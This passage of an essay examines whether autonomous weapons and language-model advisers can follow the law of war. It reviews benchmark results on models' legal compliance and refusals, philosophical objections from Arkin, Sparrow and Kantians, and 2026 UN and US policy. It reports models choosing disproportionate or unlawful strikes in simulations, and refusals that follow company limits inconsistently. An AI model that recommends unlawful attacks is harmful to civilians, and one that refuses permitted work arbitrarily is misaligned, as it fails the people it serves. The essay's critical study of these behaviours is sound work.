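Drinkall warns that half the available options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there was no human comparison group. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, cites an earlier experiment that had one. In that experiment, a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their decisions.

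### Stating the law and following it

GPT-4o could state the rules it broke in these simulations. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4 per cent. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the legal rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model has to recognise those rules but does not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

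*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The tests ran in January and February 2026, so the models are newer than those Drinkall tested, though their makers have released others since.

| Model | Decisions that complied with the law | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
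| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, more than any other type. This seems to fit the prediction that models find weighing outcomes harder than obeying prohibitions. But attacks on protected sites and indiscriminate attacks on civilians, which both break prohibitions, together made up 46 per cent, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often the scenarios tested each rule. The pattern is clearer among the strongest models, whose errors were mostly subtle, such as misjudging proportionality. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

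A drone without a reliable radio link might have to carry a small model, and engineers often compress such models by storing their weights less precisely. Compressing one model to 4-bit weights cut its compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

Refusals did not reliably reflect legal judgment. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar. The limits that AI companies place on military use may explain this difference better than the law does. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance slightly, by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

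Li and colleagues also removed information from the scenarios. When they left out details of terrain and nearby civilians but kept troop numbers, models often just compared the sizes of the forces, whereas a cautious adviser would have asked where the civilians were.

Three of the models under test also acted as judges, scoring compliance with checklists that military lawyers had written. In a trial on 27 scenarios, the two best judges each disagreed with human experts twice, or about 7 per cent of the time. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's violation rate of 8 per cent, which makes the order of the top models uncertain, but not their lead over the small models. For proportionality, the lawyers had to decide how much harm was too much. Experts in earlier surveys disagreed widely on that question, so a high score means that a model agreed with these particular lawyers.

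### From a test to a real target

A trolley question presents every fact as certain, including who will die. A model advising on a real attack may rely on a report in which a classifier has mistaken a farmer for a soldier. Trolley questions are also famous, so a model may repeat an answer from its training text. A simulation adds a sequence of decisions and an enemy that responds, but its designer still chooses the available actions and the consequences of each strike. Neither test can predict how many civilians a model's advice would kill in a particular war.

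Failures in simulation are still informative, more so than successes. A model that attacks a refugee camp in a simulation when the option is labelled "refugee camp" should not choose targets without close supervision. A model that makes no unlawful choice in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true error rate of about 0.3 per cent, or three in every 1,000 decisions, and real decisions may be harder than the tests.

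A more useful test would change one detail at a time. Researchers could write pairs of scenarios about the ammunition lorry that differ only in whether the civilian driver is heading for a firing position or a port, or whether two or twenty people are nearby. Those changes should affect how the model treats the driver or assesses the harm, but changing the country's name or the order of the options should not. Because the right response to each change follows from the law, researchers could run thousands of pairs without first agreeing on how many deaths are excessive.

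## Whether a machine may apply these rules at all

Some critics would object to letting a drone decide whom to kill even if it passed every test of discrimination and proportionality. Others think armies should prefer such a drone if it would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what makes a killing wrong.

### Soldiers' failings and the case for robots

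The best-known argument from results comes from Arkin, who designed the ethical governor. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he accepts that robots will make mistakes in battle but is convinced they can behave better than soldiers.

A robot does not have to protect itself. If it is unsure whether a man is carrying a rifle, it can move closer or wait, even at the risk of being destroyed. It feels no fear or anger. It could have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore evidence that does not fit what they expect. Arkin says this may have contributed when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could report violations, and soldiers who knew this might commit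 fewer.

Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

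The finding about anger supports Arkin's explanation, although heavy fighting could have caused both the anger and the violations. But the survey covers only the people a robot would replace, and a robot that never kicks a prisoner in anger may still make other errors, such as mistaking a farmer for a soldier.

To test the argument, researchers would have to compare robots and people under the same conditions. For the drone over the market, the fair comparison is with a crew flying the same aircraft by remote control. The crew has the same sensors and is in no danger, so two of the robot's advantages disappear. Researchers would need to count how often each attacked civilians or surrendering soldiers, and also how many lawful targets each missed, since a drone that never fired would make no wrongful attacks. If crews attacked wrongly in 1 per cent of decisions and drones in 0.5 per cent,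 researchers would need nearly 5,000 decisions by each to show the difference reliably.

Arkin offers no such comparison. He wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed, and listed distinguishing combatants from civilians among the remaining problems. The governor's simulations could not show whether a machine could make this distinction, because they assumed correct identification, and the quadcopter in the REBAR tests was not fit for use near bystanders.

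Real strikes could provide better evidence. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones that can attack independently have already operated in a few conflict zones. To learn from those attacks, researchers would need the military's records and an independent count of the dead.

A robot without emotions would also lack the emotions that restrain soldiers. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which 80 per cent had the chance to fire at enemy positions but only 15 per cent did. Historians have disputed these figures, but if they are even roughly right, many soldiers did not fire when they could have. Arkin takes the figures as evidence that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". The same reluctance to fire might lead a soldier to spare a frightened teenager whom the law would allow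 him to shoot. A drone would spare the teenager only if its designers had built it to do so.

### Fewer mistakes per attack, but more attacks

Militaries have reasons unrelated to protecting civilians for wanting autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that a remotely piloted drone depends on a satellite link, which an enemy can jam or destroy. Its operators need salaries, training and medical care. Air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, and a submarine that must stay hidden cannot stay in contact with an operator.

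If attacks become cheaper and put no crew at risk, governments may order more of them. Suppose an army's crews make 100 strikes and kill 20 civilians. If autonomous drones halved civilian deaths per strike but the army used them for 300 strikes, they would kill 30 civilians, 10 more than the crews did.

The extra strikes might save lives by weakening the enemy, but a supporter who argues this has to show that they do more good than harm, which is much harder than showing that a drone makes fewer mistakes. The objection also applies to weapons that are not autonomous, such as remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles, because they too keep the attacker's crews out of danger.

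Sparrow also objects to Arkin's view that it is enough for robots to do better than soldiers typically do, which he calls an essentially consequentialist assumption. If there is something wrong with killing by machine, the bad record of soldiers does not remove that wrong, just as a landlord who spies on his tenants is still spying on them even if the previous landlord did it more.

### A machine has no will

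Kant distinguished doing what duty requires from doing it because duty requires it. In his example, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper acts correctly, but his action has no moral worth. A drone that spares civilians because its software blocks the attack also acts correctly, but it has no motive.

Ulgen identifies four features of Kant's rational agents. They can understand and reason, set universal moral rules and be subject to them, use reason to guide their actions, and reflect on their own conduct. Being subject to the rules matters as much as making them. A soldier who wills that armies spare prisoners may become a prisoner himself, while a drone has nothing at stake in the rule.

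This is a good argument that the drone is not a moral agent, but it does not show that anyone does wrong by using it. Kant's duties of right, which Wright's program encodes, concern only outward conduct. The commander who sends the drone does have a will, so a Kantian can test her maxim instead. Her maxim might be to cut off the enemy's supplies by sending out a drone that attacks whatever its software classifies as an ammunition lorry. Whether that maxim is acceptable depends partly on what she knows about the classifier.

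One response to the objection is to build a machine that has a will, but Ryan Tonkens argues in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009) that this would violate Kant's principles. A machine that was a rational agent in Kant's sense would have dignity, and its makers would have created it merely as a means to their own purposes. If they had also programmed it to always obey the moral law, it would lack the freedom that Kant thought moral agents must have.

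Tonkens's argument is especially strong for weapons. An army that built a drone with a will and sent it into battle would be conscripting someone who had never had any other life. If robots had wills, Arkin's point that commanders can sacrifice them without hesitation would be a reason not to build them. But the argument does not apply to a program like Singh's, which checks maxims for contradictions and has no purposes of its own, so no one wrongs it by building it.

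### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine cannot reproduce it. The second is that a machine could not make decisions for the right reasons, even if its decisions were as good as a person's or better.

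Purves and colleagues give the example of a racist who joins the army when his country is fighting a just war against people he hates. He obeys the rules of discrimination and proportionality, but he kills each enemy soldier out of hatred. Something seems wrong with what he does, although a better soldier might have killed the same people. A drone does not hate anyone, but it cannot act for the reasons that justify the killing either. Purves and colleagues conclude that its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect. Other considerations, such as saving more civilians, might still outweigh that deficiency.

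Part of the intuition about the racist may come from the risk that he would start killing civilians once nobody was watching. A drone that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching does not pose that risk. The racist also has a bad motive, whereas the drone has none. People may condemn his hatred without thinking that whatever selects a target must have a good motive.

### Respect for the person killed

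Nagel thought that an attacker should be able to justify the attack to its victim. Sparrow uses Nagel's work to argue that using an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers fails to respect their humanity, even when the weapon kills them lawfully and without error. Ulgen's appeal to human dignity supports a similar objection. When a drone shoots a man because a classifier's score has passed a threshold, nobody has considered whether that particular man should die.

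Sparrow acknowledges that the strongest form of his argument treats the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a weapon that a commander uses to kill, a person still made a decision and could explain it to the victim. Whether the commander's choice of weapon is disrespectful then depends on convention, as does whether it is rude to wear a hat at a funeral. Sparrow still thinks that what an army expresses through its treatment of its enemies is important enough to support a ban. But conventions change, and if armies used these weapons for thirty years, people might find them no more insulting than artillery.

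Defenders can point out that older weapons do not deliberate either. A missile has no motives, and a gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, but does choose that trench at that moment. Nobody chooses the person who steps on a mine, and Sparrow places mines at one end of a range of autonomous devices, with human beings at the other. But most states have banned antipersonnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians after a war, which makes them an awkward precedent for defenders.

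Sparrow limits his discussion to weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, people cannot be sure what they will attack and why. A drone sent to attack one trench within the hour is almost as predictable as artillery. The objection is stronger for a drone that searches a whole province for a month, because the commander has decided much less about whom it will kill.

Another reply appeals to the victims' interests. A woman buying bread in the market has more reason to care whether the missile hits her than whether anyone fired it from a good motive. If a human crew would kill ten shoppers by mistake and a drone would kill one, an army that kept the crew for moral reasons would be accepting nine more deaths. This reply is strong for civilians but weaker for the soldier driving the lorry, because a more accurate weapon is more likely to kill him.

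### Who answers for a mistake

When a missile hits a school, investigators can find out who aimed it. If an autonomous weapon hits one, the commander can say she did not choose the school, the programmer can say he did not send the weapon, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon itself.

The usual reply is that designers and commanders are responsible, as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it loose. This reply holds if they could foresee the danger. A commander who knows that half the people a drone flags in a crowded district are civilians, and sends it there anyway, has knowingly accepted those deaths. It would be less fair to blame her for a fault that thorough testing had not revealed, although her state could still compensate the victims.

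So responsibility depends partly on keeping the weapon predictable. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, proposes that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing the terms of its mission, for example by learning during the mission, without human intervention.

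### What a flawless drone would leave unresolved

Sparrow thinks the debate about accuracy does not prove that autonomous weapons are inherently incapable of discrimination. He thinks their use against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but accepts that they might discriminate well enough in restricted settings.

Suppose engineers built a drone that never mistook a civilian for a combatant, always recognised surrender and never caused excessive harm. The objections about accuracy would no longer apply, and there would be few unlawful deaths for anyone to answer for unless commanders misused the drone. The claim that rules cannot capture moral judgment would also matter less in practice, because the drone would reach the right decisions by other means. But nobody could confirm that its judgments of proportionality were flawless, because experts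 disagree so widely about how much harm is excessive.

Better performance would not stop governments from ordering more attacks, and might encourage them. It also would not give the drone a will, let it act for the right reasons or change what its use expresses towards enemy soldiers. A strict Kantian could hold that using the drone disrespects those soldiers and is wrong however many civilians it saves. But to justify keeping a less accurate human crew, the Kantian would have to explain why disrespect towards a soldier whom the crew could lawfully kill anyway matters more than the lives of the civilians the crew would kill by mistake. The difference between what killing by drone and killing by crew express is based on convention, and does not seem important enough to justify those civilian deaths.

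This conclusion depends on the drone being more accurate. Until someone has shown that it is, the Kantian objections and the risk to civilians both count against using it.

### Law and policy in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

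States disagreed about the result, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued, much as Arkin does, that autonomous weapons could reduce humanitarian harm.

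The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's last day, the chair distinguished between a particular enemy formation that officers have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects. A drone that searches for ammunition lorries would therefore count as autonomous. At the same session, Türkiye insisted that the text's references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

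The Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes stricter rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that has carried troops may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank is much less likely to change its role. These rules would still let the drone attack an army lorry and kill the soldier driving it. The restriction makes sense as a way to reduce mistakes, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that killing by machine is disrespectful in itself.

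The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that a large majority of states backed a new General Assembly resolution in October. The treaty's members met again in November and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

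The UN texts contain only some of the moral arguments, most prominently accountability. The expert group's draft of December 2025 includes the principle that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution from the same month, lists a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns. It also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, so it contains both Arkin's hope and the main reply to it.

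The draft also calls for "due regard for ethical considerations", without specifying them, and refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The draft, the resolution and the ICRC's working paper do not mention dignity, a machine's lack of will or the need to kill for the right reasons. The draft requires human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law. That reason would disappear if a machine could comply better without human control, but an objection based on respect would remain.

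American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before deployment. A commander could exercise this judgment by choosing where and when to send a drone, without approving each shot. The 2023 version also refers to the department's ethical principles for AI, which include responsibility and reliability but not respect for the people the weapons kill.

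The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

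According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The cases concerned national security and free speech, so neither ruling settles whether a machine may choose whom to kill.
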